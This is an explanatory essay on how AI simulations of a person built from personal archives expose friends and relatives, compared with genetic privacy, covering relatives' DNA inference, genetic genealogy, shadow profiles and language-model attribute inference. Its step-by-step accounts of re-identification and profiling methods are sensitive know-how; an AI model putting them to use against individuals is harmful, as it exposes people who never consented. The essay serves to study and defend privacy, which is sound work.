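# Consent and privacy for family and friends who appear in AI simulations of a person

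## What goes into an AI simulation of a person, and who else is in it

An AI simulation of a person is a computer system that answers questions, writes messages or takes actions the way a particular real person would. Most current simulations run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and generates a likely continuation. A builder supplies text by or about the person, and the model continues it in that person's manner. Writers also call these simulations digital duplicates, digital twins, clones or sideloads.

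People build simulations for different reasons. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (July 2026) describes startups that use emails, photos and voice recordings to simulate the dead for their families and friends. Employers have tried it too. According to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), a gaming company in Shandong, China, trained a system on the chat logs and work documents of a human-resources specialist who had left, and the system now handles routine HR questions. The South China Morning Post reported on Colleague Skill, a tool by a Shanghai engineer that is meant to turn a colleague's work messages and documents into reusable skills. Other people simulate themselves, some for research and some in the hope that part of them will outlast their bodies.

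All these projects draw on a personal archive, meaning the messages, documents, photos, recordings and notes a person accumulates, and such an archive contains a lot of information about other people. The HR specialist agreed to the use of her chat logs and found the idea "kind of fun", but the logs presumably also included messages from employees who had written to her with HR questions. In what follows, the simulated person is the person the system imitates. The builder is whoever makes the simulation, which may be the simulated person, a relative, an employer or a company. A third party is anyone else the archive or the finished system reveals something about.

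Geneticists have faced a similar problem for decades. Relatives share DNA, so a person who takes a DNA test also reveals facts about parents, siblings and children who never agreed to be tested. This is called interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. Geneticists and lawmakers have responded with several safeguards that developers of simulations might borrow. The parallel is imperfect because DNA reveals facts about blood relatives, while an archive can expose anyone the person wrote to or about, often in that other person's own words.

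Consent is a person's informed agreement, given beforehand, to a use of material about them. Notice means telling people that a use affects them, whether or not they can do anything about it. A veto is a third party's power to stop a use, or to have material about them removed, after others have agreed. Consent and veto differ most when somebody stays silent. If a friend never answers, her messages stay out of the simulation when the builder needs her consent, but stay in when she has only a veto.

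### Prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest way to build a simulation, which leaves the model itself unchanged, is to put facts about the person into the prompt, the text the model receives before it generates a reply. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier projects that used two hours of interview transcripts or a person's raw answers to a 500-question survey in the prompt. Everything in a prompt can affect every reply, so the prompt is a good place for the most important facts. But prompts have a maximum length, and a decade of messages rarely fits.

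Software can get around the limit with retrieval. It cuts the archive into short passages and stores them in a searchable index. When someone writes to the simulation, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the conversation so far and pastes them into the prompt for that one reply.

Wellyanto and colleagues built a system of this kind to imitate their lead author. He collected 434,085 messages from six platforms, written between 2013 and 2024, and the software fetched 50 passages for each reply. Those passages took up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens (a token is a few characters of text). The lead author sent 38.9 percent of the messages. The rest, roughly 265,000, came from the people he was talking to, and the archive covers 2,949 of them. He replaced names with codes and filtered out sensitive conversations by hand before adding the messages to the index.

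To test the likeness, the researchers had 20 of his friends chat with two players at a time and pick the real man. In 7 of 10 rounds, the friends chose the simulation over a human friend imitating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose the man himself over the simulation. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance, so how good the likeness was remains unclear.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model. The builder turns the archive into training examples, typically with a third party's message as the input and the simulated person's reply as the answer, and trains the model further until its output resembles those replies. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the huge set of numbers that determine its output, and can then run without the archive.

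An early homemade example shows how much can end up in a simulation. *Replacing my best friends with an LLM trained on 500,000 group chat* (Miller, 2023) describes fine-tuning a model on 488,000 messages from Miller's chat with his five closest college friends. He trained one model to play everyone, including himself, because training a separate model for each friend would have been more work. The friends were therefore both third parties and simulated people. Miller considered attaching a searchable database of facts but found he didn't need one, because the generated chats already reflected whom each friend was dating and even the name of their college landlord, who was never in the chat.

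Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared the techniques on about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Seven acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer, and they put the real reply first most often. Among the simulations, systems that combined fine-tuning with retrieval or a similar memory did best, followed by fine-tuning alone, then systems without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly supplied the tone of everyday chat, while the stored material supplied opinions and preferences. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the simulated replies to the real ones. The study covered only one volunteer and one small model, and the ranking could well change with a stronger model.

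If the pattern holds, though, it is bad for third parties. Guo and colleagues also found that automatic measures of similarity kept improving as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth. A builder who wants a good likeness therefore has a reason to use both techniques and to include old messages involving people the simulated person lost touch with long ago.

The technique also affects how a builder can remove a fact. If the fact is in a text file, the builder can delete the line that contains it. A fine-tuned model doesn't store the fact in one place that the builder can find and delete, so the reliable way to remove it is to take the material out of the archive and train again.

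### What a sideload file contains

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes the most detailed published method for simulating a person. The term comes from a Greg Egan novel, and Turchin and Sitelew use it for a model of a living person that improves as that person corrects it. They prefer very long prompts to fine-tuning, which they consider expensive, opaque and slow to correct. Fine-tuning also ties the simulation to one company's model.

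The method assumes that some facts about a person predict behavior better than others. Age, birthplace and native language predict a great deal. The name of an old literature teacher predicts very little, and a phone number the person has forgotten predicts nothing. The builder writes down at least 100 facts, preferably 500, with the most predictive first. These open the facts file, which also holds a year-by-year biography, samples of the person's inner monologue and a list of words the simulation should avoid. A separate set of general instructions, the "prompt-loader", contains around 30 rules for playing the role and can be used for anybody. Less important memories go into a long-term memory file for retrieval. Turchin's own file ran to about 800,000 tokens, most of it diaries from the previous 15 years. The last part is a style file of chat logs, from which the model copies the person's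 way of talking.

Other people turn up in nearly all of this. The diaries describe them and the chat logs quote them. The facts file goes further and gives close friends and relatives entries of their own, "smaller lists of main facts". They earn their place in the same way as everything else in the file, by helping to predict what the simulated person would do or say. Turchin also tests each new version with questions about his relationships with specific friends, so a version that left the friends out would do badly on his own test. (By his estimate, the 2024 sideload got 70 percent of facts right and caught his personality about 20 percent of the time.)

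Turchin and Sitelew recognize that a sideload can leak private data about others, but their advice on consent covers only the person being imitated, not a friend who merely has an entry in that person's file. They advise people to experiment on themselves and to ask friends before making sideloads of them. Turchin put his personality data on GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and consented on his own behalf to any experiments with it.

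Proposals about simulations of the dead have a similar gap. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes a principle of "mutual consent" from the researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, under which both the dead person and the survivor who uses the simulation must have agreed to it. The principle does not require consent from the dead person's other correspondents.

### The simulation of Igor Kiriluk

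Igor Kiriluk was a Russian computational scientist who was well connected among Moscow's transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. He died suddenly in September 2022, at 47. In January 2026, people from his circle began to build a sideload, an AI simulation of him. Kiriluk had never kept a diary, so they relied on about 2,000 pages of private communications, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and memories, recordings and photos from his mother.

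An inventory generated by Claude Code, the AI coding agent used to build the system, lists 889 summaries of chats on VKontakte, a Russian social network, along with blog entries, transcripts of phone calls and more than 60 papers. An AI wrote the summaries to capture Kiriluk's style and the patterns in his relationships. In one respect they are more revealing than the raw logs, because they state how two people got along, which a reader of the logs would have to work out. For each reply, Anthropic's Claude plans an answer, Google's Gemini writes it with the assembled file in its prompt, and Claude edits the result, so material about Kiriluk's friends passes through the systems of two companies.

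The file also grows as Kiriluk's mother, friends, colleagues and some curious strangers talk to the simulation through the messaging app Telegram. In early versions, someone might mention that one of his articles had come out months ago, and in the next conversation the simulation would again talk about finishing it. The builders added a structured list of facts that overrides older material, and the software now updates this list after every conversation. Corrections from six trusted people carry extra weight. By the system's own count, it held more than 740 sessions in 22 days of February 2026 and accumulated 14,165 lines of memory.

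The project relies on two permissions. One is from Kiriluk's mother, whom the lead builder describes as the owner of his digital rights. The other is "counterfactual", a guess that Kiriluk, given his views, would have said yes. Whether a mother can decide this for her dead son is a separate question. Neither permission comes from the people he chatted with or spoke to by phone.

### Five kinds of third party

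The term "third party" covers people in quite different situations, and a safeguard that works for some may be useless for others.

Some people are only mentioned, such as Miller's landlord or anyone who appears briefly in Turchin's diaries. They contributed nothing to the archive, may not know it exists, and are described as someone else saw them, accurately or not.

Correspondents wrote half of a conversation and chose to send their messages, but only to one reader. A builder can't simply remove their half, because a reply like "yes, but don't tell him" means little without the message before it. Wellyanto and colleagues kept the other side as context for this reason. Some platforms, such as the dating apps Tinder and Hinge, let users export only the messages they sent, and more than a quarter of the conversations in the lead author's archive came from those two apps. People on the other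 end of phone calls are correspondents too, but they contribute their voice instead of text.

Pictures and videos also include other people, many of them children. A photo can show someone's face, home and companions, and people in the background may never have noticed the camera. Text-only projects can avoid this problem by removing all multimedia content, as Wellyanto and colleagues did. The Kiriluk simulation produces an image with every reply, using photographs of him as a reference. A builder with family albums could generate images of everyone in them the same way.

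An archive can also reveal something about a person who never appears in it. If a woman's messages discuss her inherited illness, a reader learns something about her brother's risk, even if nobody names him. This kind of exposure is the most like the privacy problem in genetics, and the hardest for a builder to handle, because a search for the brother's name finds nothing.

Finally, some people become involved only when they talk to the finished simulation. Whether the system keeps what they tell it is a design choice. Turchin's 2024 sideload stayed fixed at one day in March of that year, while the Kiriluk simulation saves every session. These third parties are the easiest to reach, since the system can show them a message before they type anything. But the 20 friends in the test by Wellyanto and colleagues learned only afterwards that one of the players had been an AI, under a research protocol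 that allowed the deception.

One person may belong to several kinds. Kiriluk's mother, for example, supplied memories that presumably include her, and she now talks to the simulation in a private group.

### Anna's archive

An invented case will be useful for comparing safeguards. Anna builds a simulation of herself, so the simulated person has clearly agreed to it. The simulation uses retrieval over her notes, her photos and her messages with 300 people, and she intends to let family and friends talk to it.

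The archive includes messages from Anna's sister, who wrote to her two years ago about a medical diagnosis that she has shared with few others. If the illness runs in families, those messages are also relevant to the health of the sister's children, her parents and Anna.

Anna is estranged from her father, who hasn't written to her in years. Almost everything about him in the archive comes from her notes and her messages to friends. He would dispute some of it, but it is a large part of her life story, and a simulation without it would be a poor likeness of her.

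A close friend has sent Anna dozens of photos of the friend's young child. The child had no say in whether the friend took the photos or shared them.

That leaves nearly 300 others, most of whom Anna barely knows. In the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, half of the 4,637 conversations had five messages or fewer. If Anna's archive is similar, her list includes a former flatmate's cousin, the buyer of a secondhand bicycle and several people whose phone numbers have since changed.

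## How one person's DNA reveals facts about relatives

A person's DNA shows which inherited variants their relatives are likely to carry. Inferring these variants takes little more than Mendel's rules of inheritance. The DNA can also help someone identify a relative who left behind an anonymous DNA sample, though this requires a large database and a family tree.

### What one test result implies for a family

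People have two copies of almost every gene, one from each parent, and each parent passes on one of their own two copies at random. A dominant variant has its effect even when the other copy is normal. The variant that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, is dominant.

Suppose Anna's sister wrote to her about a diagnosis of an illness of this kind, and a test finds that the sister has one copy of a rare dominant variant. Because the variant is rare, we can assume it entered the family only once and nobody who married in carries it. Each of the sister's children has a 1/2 chance of carrying it, and each grandchild has a 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, chance. Anna's chance is also 1/2, because one of their parents must carry the variant and had a 1/2 chance of passing it to her.

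A first cousin's chance is 1/8. There is a 1/2 chance that the person inherited the variant from the parent related to the cousin. If so, one of the grandparents the person shares with the cousin had it, and the cousin's parent had a 1/2 chance of inheriting it. If that parent did, the cousin had a 1/2 chance of inheriting it too. All these are chances of carrying the variant. Whether a carrier falls ill, and at what age, depends on the illness.

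A second test in the family can turn a chance into a near certainty. If Anna's mother tests negative, the variant almost certainly came from her father. He has taken no test, but Anna now knows something about his health that he may not know. Each cousin's chance of carrying the variant rises from 1/8 to 1/4 on his side and drops to almost zero on her mother's side. The inference fails if the variant arose as a new mutation, if the laboratory made a mistake, or if he isn't the sister's biological father.

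Negative results also reveal something about relatives, but less than positive results do. If 100 men each have a 1/2 chance of carrying the variant and each has one child, about 50 of the men are carriers, and about 25 of those have a child who tests negative. The children of the 50 non-carriers all test negative. So a man whose child tests negative still has a 25 in 75, or 1/3, chance of being a carrier. If a second child also tests negative, his chance falls to 1/5.

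### Inferring a relative's whole genome

In 2013, scientists posted online the genome of HeLa, a line of cells that laboratories have grown for decades from the tissue of Henrietta Lacks, who died in 1951. Nobody had asked her relatives, who complained that the release revealed private information about the family (Telenti, Ayday and colleagues, 2014, *On genomics, kin, and privacy*).

Humbert, Ayday and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Interdependent Risks in Genomic Privacy*, worked out how much a release like that reveals. They consider an attacker who has the DNA of one or more relatives, knows the family tree, and can look up how common each variant is in the population. At each position where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the rarer letter. The attacker tries to calculate the probability of each value for the relatives whose DNA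 is hidden.

The obvious method is to list every combination of values for the whole family and add up the probabilities. A family of 11 has about 177,000 combinations at a single position. Neighboring positions tend to be inherited together, and an attacker who wants to use that fact has to consider many positions at once, which soon makes the list far too long for any computer.

Humbert and colleagues avoid the list with a graphical model, a diagram that has a node for each person and arrows from parents to children. It relies on the fact that once both parents' values are known, their own ancestors add no information about the child. The probability for the whole family therefore splits into small factors:

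P(family) = product of P(founder) × product of P(child | mother, father)

The probabilities for founders, the people whose parents aren't in the tree, come from population statistics, and those for everyone else come from Mendel's rules. For example, if each parent has one copy of the rarer letter, the child has 0, 1 or 2 copies with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

An algorithm called belief propagation then works out the probabilities for each hidden person. Each node sends its neighbors a short list of numbers, called a message, that sums up what the evidence on its side implies for them. Suppose the rarer letter makes up 10 percent of all copies in the population. Before anyone in the family takes a test, a man has 0, 1 or 2 copies with probabilities of 81, 18 and 1 percent. Then a test shows that his child has two copies. A man with no copies can't pass one on, a man with one does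 so half the time, and a man with two always does, so the message from child to father is (0, 1/2, 1). Multiplying the two lists gives 0, 9 and 1, which rescale to 0, 90 and 10 percent. The father must therefore have at least one copy, which in turn changes the estimates for his parents and siblings.

Siblings form loops in the diagram, which could make the algorithm count the same evidence twice. The researchers remove the loops by merging each mother, father and child into one node, which keeps the answer exact. To also use the links between neighboring DNA positions, they leave the loops in and repeat the messages until the numbers settle, usually after 7 to 15 rounds. The result is approximate, but this method helps when the attacker has incomplete DNA data. The exact version took about 34 minutes on one machine to cover roughly 82,000 positions for a whole family.

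### Measuring how much privacy is left

Humbert and colleagues use three measures of what remains private at a position. The expected estimation error is the average distance between the attacker's guess and the truth:

E = Σ P(guess) × |truth − guess|

The attacker's error is 0 when the attacker is certain and right, and at most 2. If the father in the example really has one copy, the error falls from 0.82 to 0.10 when the attacker sees his child's DNA.

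Normalized entropy measures how unsure the attacker is, whatever the truth may be:

H = −Σ P(guess) × log P(guess) / log 3

The attacker's uncertainty is 1 when all three values are equally likely and 0 when the attacker has no doubt. For the father, it falls from 0.48 to 0.30. The last measure is the share of the original uncertainty that remains, about 62 percent for him. To get a score for a particular disease, the researchers average any of these measures over the positions linked to it, giving more weight to positions that matter more.

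An attacker who guesses someone's DNA can be confident and wrong, so a guess can have low uncertainty and high error. Humbert and colleagues found an example on OpenSNP, a website where people published their genetic data. Seven users had reported that a parent had Alzheimer's disease and had also published the relevant part of their own DNA. The researchers hid the users' DNA and tried to guess it, with and without the parent's diagnosis. Six of the seven had the ordinary version at the most informative position, and for them the diagnosis raised the error from 0.3 to 0.47 because it pushed the guess toward the risky version. Measured by error, their privacy improved, but an insurer who acted on the guess would still have treated them as higher risks.

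The main test used a three-generation family from Utah whose DNA is available to researchers. Humbert and colleagues included four grandparents, two parents and five of the eleven children. They hid one person's values at 81,899 positions on chromosome 1, then revealed the relatives' values one relative at a time.

| Hidden person | Relatives the attacker has | Error left, compared with having none | Positions where the true value gets over 90% probability |
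|---|---|---|---|
| Child | None | 100% | 20% |
| Child | One parent | 70% | 28% |
| Child | Both parents | 37% | 64% |
| Child | Both parents and a sibling | 37% | 64% |
| Parent | Both of the parent's own parents | 50% | 57% |
| Parent | Two children | 60% | 38% |
| Grandparent | One child | 72% | 28% |
| Grandparent | Spouse and one grandchild | 91% | 23% |

An attacker without any relatives' DNA can already guess well at a fifth of the positions, because almost everyone has the same letter there. Once the attacker has both parents' DNA, a sibling's DNA adds nothing, since each child inherits a separate random mix from the same two parents. The attacker still doesn't know which copy each parent passed on. When a parent's DNA is hidden, each additional child's DNA reveals more about it, and with the DNA of everyone else in the family, the error for the parent was close to zero. These results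 come from one chromosome in one family, but Mendel's rules are the same for everyone, so I expect broadly similar results in other families.

Withholding part of the data gave limited protection. In a smaller test with 100 positions per person, the researchers revealed a random tenth of the family's values, and the error in estimating values across the family fell to almost a third of what it had been. Many of the missing values could be inferred from the links between neighboring positions.

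To see whether an outsider could do this to real people, the researchers identified some OpenSNP users from their names and profile pictures, then looked for their families on Facebook and elsewhere. They found the names of 29 relatives of six users. Two of the six had each published about a million DNA positions, including the two that matter most for inherited Alzheimer's risk. This data reduced an attacker's uncertainty about close relatives' risk from about 0.5 to 0.3, even though the relatives had published nothing about their genes. Some of the same researchers later used the approach to work out what a person could release within limits set by relatives, which is closer to giving relatives a veto.

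### Finding a person through a cousin

Identification relies on stretches of identical DNA that two relatives inherit from their common ancestors. These stretches get fewer and shorter with every generation, because parents shuffle their two copies of each chromosome before passing one on. Geneticists measure the stretches in centimorgans (cM). A stretch one cM long has roughly a 1 percent chance of being cut by this shuffling in one generation. The total length that two people share roughly indicates how closely they are related.

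Genetic genealogy identifies an unknown person by searching a DNA database for their relatives, which is called a familial search, and combining the results with family trees. Genealogists trace the matches back to shared ancestors, then work forward through the descendants until they find someone who fits. Consumer DNA tests read around 700,000 positions in the genome, so the search can reach distant cousins. Police DNA databases can't be used for this method because they record only about 20 sites, enough to recognize a person or a close relative.

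In 2018, investigators used a distant relative's DNA to catch the Golden State Killer, a serial rapist and murderer in California. They uploaded the killer's DNA profile to GEDmatch, a website where people compare results from different testing companies, and found a third cousin. Five genealogists then took four months to identify him, and an ordinary forensic test confirmed the result. A search for the killer in a 1987 double murder went faster. It found one relative on his father's side and one on his mother's, and the two family lines met in a single family. That family had three daughters and one son, so the son was the only candidate because the killer was male.

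*Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) used data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. It projected that about 60 percent of searches for someone of European descent would find a third cousin or closer. An earlier version, *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), used 600,000 people and found a match of at least 100 centimorgans of shared DNA, typical of a third cousin, in 46 percent of searches. The researchers excluded first cousins and closer relatives because customers often buy kits for close family, which would have inflated the rate. Erlich and Shor worked for MyHeritage, the testing company whose data they used, but 30 searches they ran on GEDmatch gave a higher rate, about 75 percent.

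When a DNA search finds a third cousin of the person sought, the preprint estimates that about 850 people are related to that cousin at the right distance, assuming couples have 2.5 children on average. Limiting the search to within 100 miles of the cousin leaves 369 people. Knowing the person's age to within ten years reduces the list to 33, and knowing their sex reduces it to 16 or 17. Adding the exact year of birth leaves one or two. These are averages from models and old family trees, and they assume that the person lives near the cousin, so a real search can go much worse. The other people on the list lose privacy too, because an investigator may look into their ages, addresses and parentage before ruling them out.

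The method can also identify people who are not criminals. The published study traced an anonymous woman who had donated her DNA for research. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* (2024) reports that the researchers found her surname through relatives who had uploaded their own results to GEDmatch.

### Why a small database reaches almost everyone

Most people have far more third cousins than they have ever met. Let r be the fraction of a population that is in the database, and N the number of third cousins a person has. The chance that a given cousin is missing is 1 − r. If cousins join independently of each other, the chance that all of them are missing is (1 − r)^N, so the chance of finding at least one is

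1 − (1 − r)^N

A person has eight pairs of great-great-grandparents. If each couple has 2.5 children, each pair had 1.5 children besides the person's own ancestor, and each of those children has 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 great-grandchildren. That makes N about 190 third cousins. If 2 percent of the population is in the database, the formula gives 1 − 0.98^190, or about 98 percent. It gives 85 percent if 1 percent of the population is in the database, and 61 percent if half a percent is.

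The real chance is somewhat lower, because a cousin can be in the database without showing up as a match. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* (Becerra-Loaiza, González-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) notes that some distant relatives share little or no detectable DNA. The preprint by Erlich and colleagues counts two people as a match only if they share at least two stretches of DNA longer than 6 cM. Under its model, about 79 percent of third cousins meet that threshold, but only about a fifth of fourth cousins do. Counting only the third cousins who meet it lowers the chance from 98 percent to about 95. Cousins also don't join the database independently, because testing runs in families, so some people have many relatives in it and others have none.

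Including closer relatives raises the chance of a match again. With them included, the published paper put the threshold at about 3 million Americans of European descent, or 2 percent of the adults in that group. According to a passage quoted in *A cost–benefit analysis for use of large SNP panels*, more than 99 percent of the group would then have at least one third-cousin match, and more than 65 percent would have a second-cousin match. Refusing to take a test is therefore poor protection, because the decisions that matter are mostly made by distant cousins whom the person couldn't ask.

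### The databases in 2026

All these rates date from 2018, and the databases have grown a lot since. The earlier figures below come from the preprint, and the later ones from The DNA Geek's *Database Sizes* (2026), a post on a genetic genealogy blog.

| Database | May 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AncestryDNA | 9 million | Nearly 30 million |
| 23andMe | 5 million | Just under 14 million |
| MyHeritage | 1.4 million | 9.6 million |
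| GEDmatch | 1 million | 2.2 million (projected) |
| FamilyTreeDNA | 1 million | 1.8 million (projected) |

The DNA Geek counts a total of more than 54 million kits available for matching. The number of people is smaller, because some test with several companies, but it is still many times the 3 million in the 2018 estimate. A customer of the largest company who has American ancestors of European descent can therefore expect to find cousins there, whether or not those cousins wanted to be found.

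Investigators have fewer profiles to search, typically those in GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA. Together these databases hold perhaps 4 million profiles, but they overlap, include people from all over the world, and aren't fully open to police searches. The data available to police may therefore not have reached the 2018 threshold, even though the consumer databases passed it long ago.

A bigger database also doesn't show how many searches now succeed. The 60 percent figure is probably too low now, but it was a projection for one ethnic group, and agencies still lack good data on how the method performs for others. *New research study will evaluate how forensic genetic genealogy performs* announces a project by RTI, an American research institute, to measure this across several populations.

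After finding a match, genealogists still have to work out the family tree. Wein and Sommers (2026), in *FIGGsolver*, describe this work as a key bottleneck that recent changes at Ancestry have made worse. They propose an algorithm that picks the genealogist's next step, such as which match to trace back or which couple's descendants to look up. It has helped with real cases that had been hard to solve, including more than a dozen that mostly involved Black or Hispanic people, who are typically harder to identify because their relatives in the databases are more distant and the genealogical records are thinner. Wein and Sommers give no figures on how well the algorithm performs.

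## How one person's records reveal facts about family and friends

A personal archive can expose a third party in three ways. It may contain a direct statement, such as the message in which Anna's sister describes her diagnosis. A reader or a program may also infer something that nobody wrote down, because friends tend to be alike and people's wording reveals more than they intend. Finally, a builder who has both sides of a conversation can reconstruct the other person, even to the point of simulating them.

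### Types of privacy dependency

*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) sorts cases of interdependent privacy by whether a social tie, a similarity or a difference connects the two people. Natalie Ram's review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, lists the mechanisms the paper describes for each type of connection.

Most of the exposure in an archive comes from ties between people. In a "passthrough", someone hands on what another person told them, as Anna does when she adds her sister's messages to the simulation. "Bycatch" is information about bystanders that someone collects while recording another person, as happens with police body cameras and with family photos that have strangers in the background. A tie can also identify someone. If Anna has only one sister and replaces her name with a code, a message about "our parents" still shows who wrote it. An investigator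 interested in Anna may also look into someone because they are her friend.

An observer who relies on similarity assumes that a person shares some trait with people who resemble them. Those people may be friends, strangers of the same age and sex, or people who share only some obscure pattern that an advertiser found in their data. Insurers do this when they set a price for a whole group.

Comparing people's records can expose someone in three ways. The first is elimination, which genealogists used to solve the 1987 double murder once they had found a family with three daughters and one son. The second is anomaly detection, where one person's data stand out from those of many ordinary people. The third is adverse inference, where refusing to disclose something looks suspicious because nearly everyone else has disclosed it. For example, if Anna's simulation talks freely about 299 people but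 declines to discuss one, users may guess that this person objected and wonder why.

### Direct statements

People already give AI systems a lot of information about others without meaning to expose anyone. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand interdependent privacy, describes a journalist who pasted WhatsApp messages into a chatbot to get help with an article. The messages contained information about people who had no part in the decision to share them. Each case in the test lists these "secondary subjects" and describes what the material reveals about them. A builder could ask a model to make a similar list before using an archive.

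Direct statements about family and friends are the easiest disclosures to find, but a search for names can miss some of them. Anna's sister, for example, may appear as "sis", as "she" or as the unnamed sender of a photo from a hospital.

### Inference from friends

It may be easy to guess things about Anna's friends even if they told her very little. Researchers have studied this on social networks, where they could check their guesses against the truth.

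The early studies dealt with people who had never joined a social network. Members often upload their contact lists, which include non-members. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) found in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* that these lists and the confirmed friendships between members were enough to deduce a substantial share of the relationships between non-members. A company could also keep a file of inferred facts about each non-member, which researchers call a shadow profile.

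Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, tried to construct shadow profiles from 3.4 million public profiles on Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. Many of the public profiles gave the user's gender and the gender of the people they wanted to date. Account numbers showed the order in which people had joined, so the researchers could treat later arrivals as outsiders and test what Friendster could have inferred about them before they joined. They trained a program on members' data to predict gender and sexual orientation from the profiles of friends and friends of friends, then applied it to outsiders who appeared in members' contact lists.

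With 60 percent of users inside and 90 percent of those sharing their contacts, the program gave the correct answer, out of six options, for 52 percent of the outsiders who had at least one friend inside. Answering "heterosexual man" every time would have done nearly as well, because about 47 percent of the users who stated an interest were heterosexual men. Accuracy was higher for outsiders with more friends inside, and for those whose friends were well connected.

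Results also differed widely between groups, which the overall figure doesn't show. In a related test on members who kept their orientation private, predictions improved 12 times as fast for gay men as for heterosexual men as other members revealed their orientation. The program found only 2 to 4 percent of gay women, but at best about 60 percent of the women it identified as gay were gay. So a method that misses almost everyone in a group can still expose a few people with some confidence.

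Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, repeated the historical test and added relationship status. Predictions improved as the network grew and as members shared more contacts, and each factor strengthened the other's effect. Garcia cautioned that these results don't prove that platforms create shadow profiles, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

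Location was much easier to guess. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, sampled 1,017 Twitter users and could establish where 630 of them lived. For each of these users, they guessed the most common city among friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had shared their contacts through the mobile app. They guessed the right city 32 percent of the time, and half the guesses were within 69 kilometers of the user's actual location. When they used random users instead of friends, the median error was 6,309 kilometers.

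### Predicting what a person will write

A simulation imitates someone's writing, so it matters how far friends' writing can stand in for a person's own. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, examined 30.9 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. They estimated the entropy rate of each user's posts, which is the average number of bits of information needed to specify the next word when the earlier words are known:

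h = N log₂ N / Σ Λᵢ

N is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of words, starting at word i, that hasn't appeared before. If someone who often writes "see you at the" writes "see you at the station" for the first time, Λ is 5 at "see" because the first four words have appeared together before but all five haven't. People who repeat long phrases have high values of Λ and therefore a low entropy rate.

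The typical user had an entropy rate of about 6.6 bits, which means the next word was as uncertain as a choice among roughly 97 (2^6.6) equally likely words, compared with the average user's vocabulary of about 5,000. The researchers converted the entropy rate into predictability, an upper limit on how often any method could guess the next word correctly, which averaged 53 percent.

The researchers then looked for the repeated runs in friends' earlier posts instead of the user's own. A single friend's posts were usually a poor substitute, but the posts of eight or nine friends together made the user about as predictable as the user's own posts did. Extrapolated to a large number of friends, the limit was 60.8 percent, and adding the user's own posts raised it only to 64.0 percent. By this measure, a platform would keep about 95 percent of its ability to predict someone who had deleted their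 account.

The 95 percent figure overstates what friends reveal. Random posts by strangers gave a limit of 51.2 percent, because everyone uses common English phrases and many people discuss the same news. Friends therefore add only about ten percentage points, and this added part is what could support a profile of a particular person. The study calculated these limits but didn't build a system that reached them.

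How much simulations reveal about someone depends heavily on how many of their friends' records are held in one place. Anna's archive has only one friend's records about each of her correspondents, though these are private and often go back years. A company that hosted simulations of nine of someone's closest friends would hold a collection much more like the one Bagrow and colleagues studied. They also found that posts by people who often contacted a user were more informative about that user. If private messages follow the same pattern, Anna's archive reveals most about the people she writes to often.

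### Inference by language models

The social network studies relied on friend lists, city names and repeated phrases. A language model can also use the meaning of a text. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker puts someone's writing into a prompt and asks a model to infer the author's personal attributes, such as age, location or gender. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) scores an attack by the number of attributes the model gets right, averaged over the people in the data.

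Models can infer such facts even when no record states them. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests this by having a model use meaning, context and style, then explain its reasoning and rate its certainty. The test mimics how an attacker could combine many weak clues. For example, a message about a late tram, another about a school holiday and a third with a regional word for bread roll might together identify someone's town, though none would alone.

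Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system of four AI agents that automatically collects the posts of someone writing under a pseudonym and compiles a profile. It was highly effective on two real datasets and a synthetic one, and the attributes it found were sensitive and useful for identifying the person. Photos can also reveal personal information. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), models infer more from images as their general abilities improve, and those that reason about images are good at working out where someone took a picture. Current models are considerably stronger than those in the survey, so the risk has probably grown.

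All the text attacks are designed to profile the author. Anna's archive has about 300 other authors, and anyone with access to the files could run the same prompt on each of them. People who appear only in Anna's notes are harder to profile this way, because the notes reflect her style and her choice of what to mention.

### How many people a few simulations would reach

The chance that someone appears in at least one simulation follows the same formula as the chance of finding a third cousin in a DNA database, 1 − (1 − r)^N. Here r is the fraction of people who build simulations, and N is the number of people whose archives include the person. Bagrow and colleagues mention Dunbar's number as a value for N, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 meaningful relationships.

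| Fraction who build a simulation | 50 contacts | 150 contacts | 300 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | more than 99% |

If 2 percent of people build simulations of themselves, someone with 150 contacts has about a 95 percent chance of appearing in at least one, and will appear in three on average, even if they refuse to build their own.

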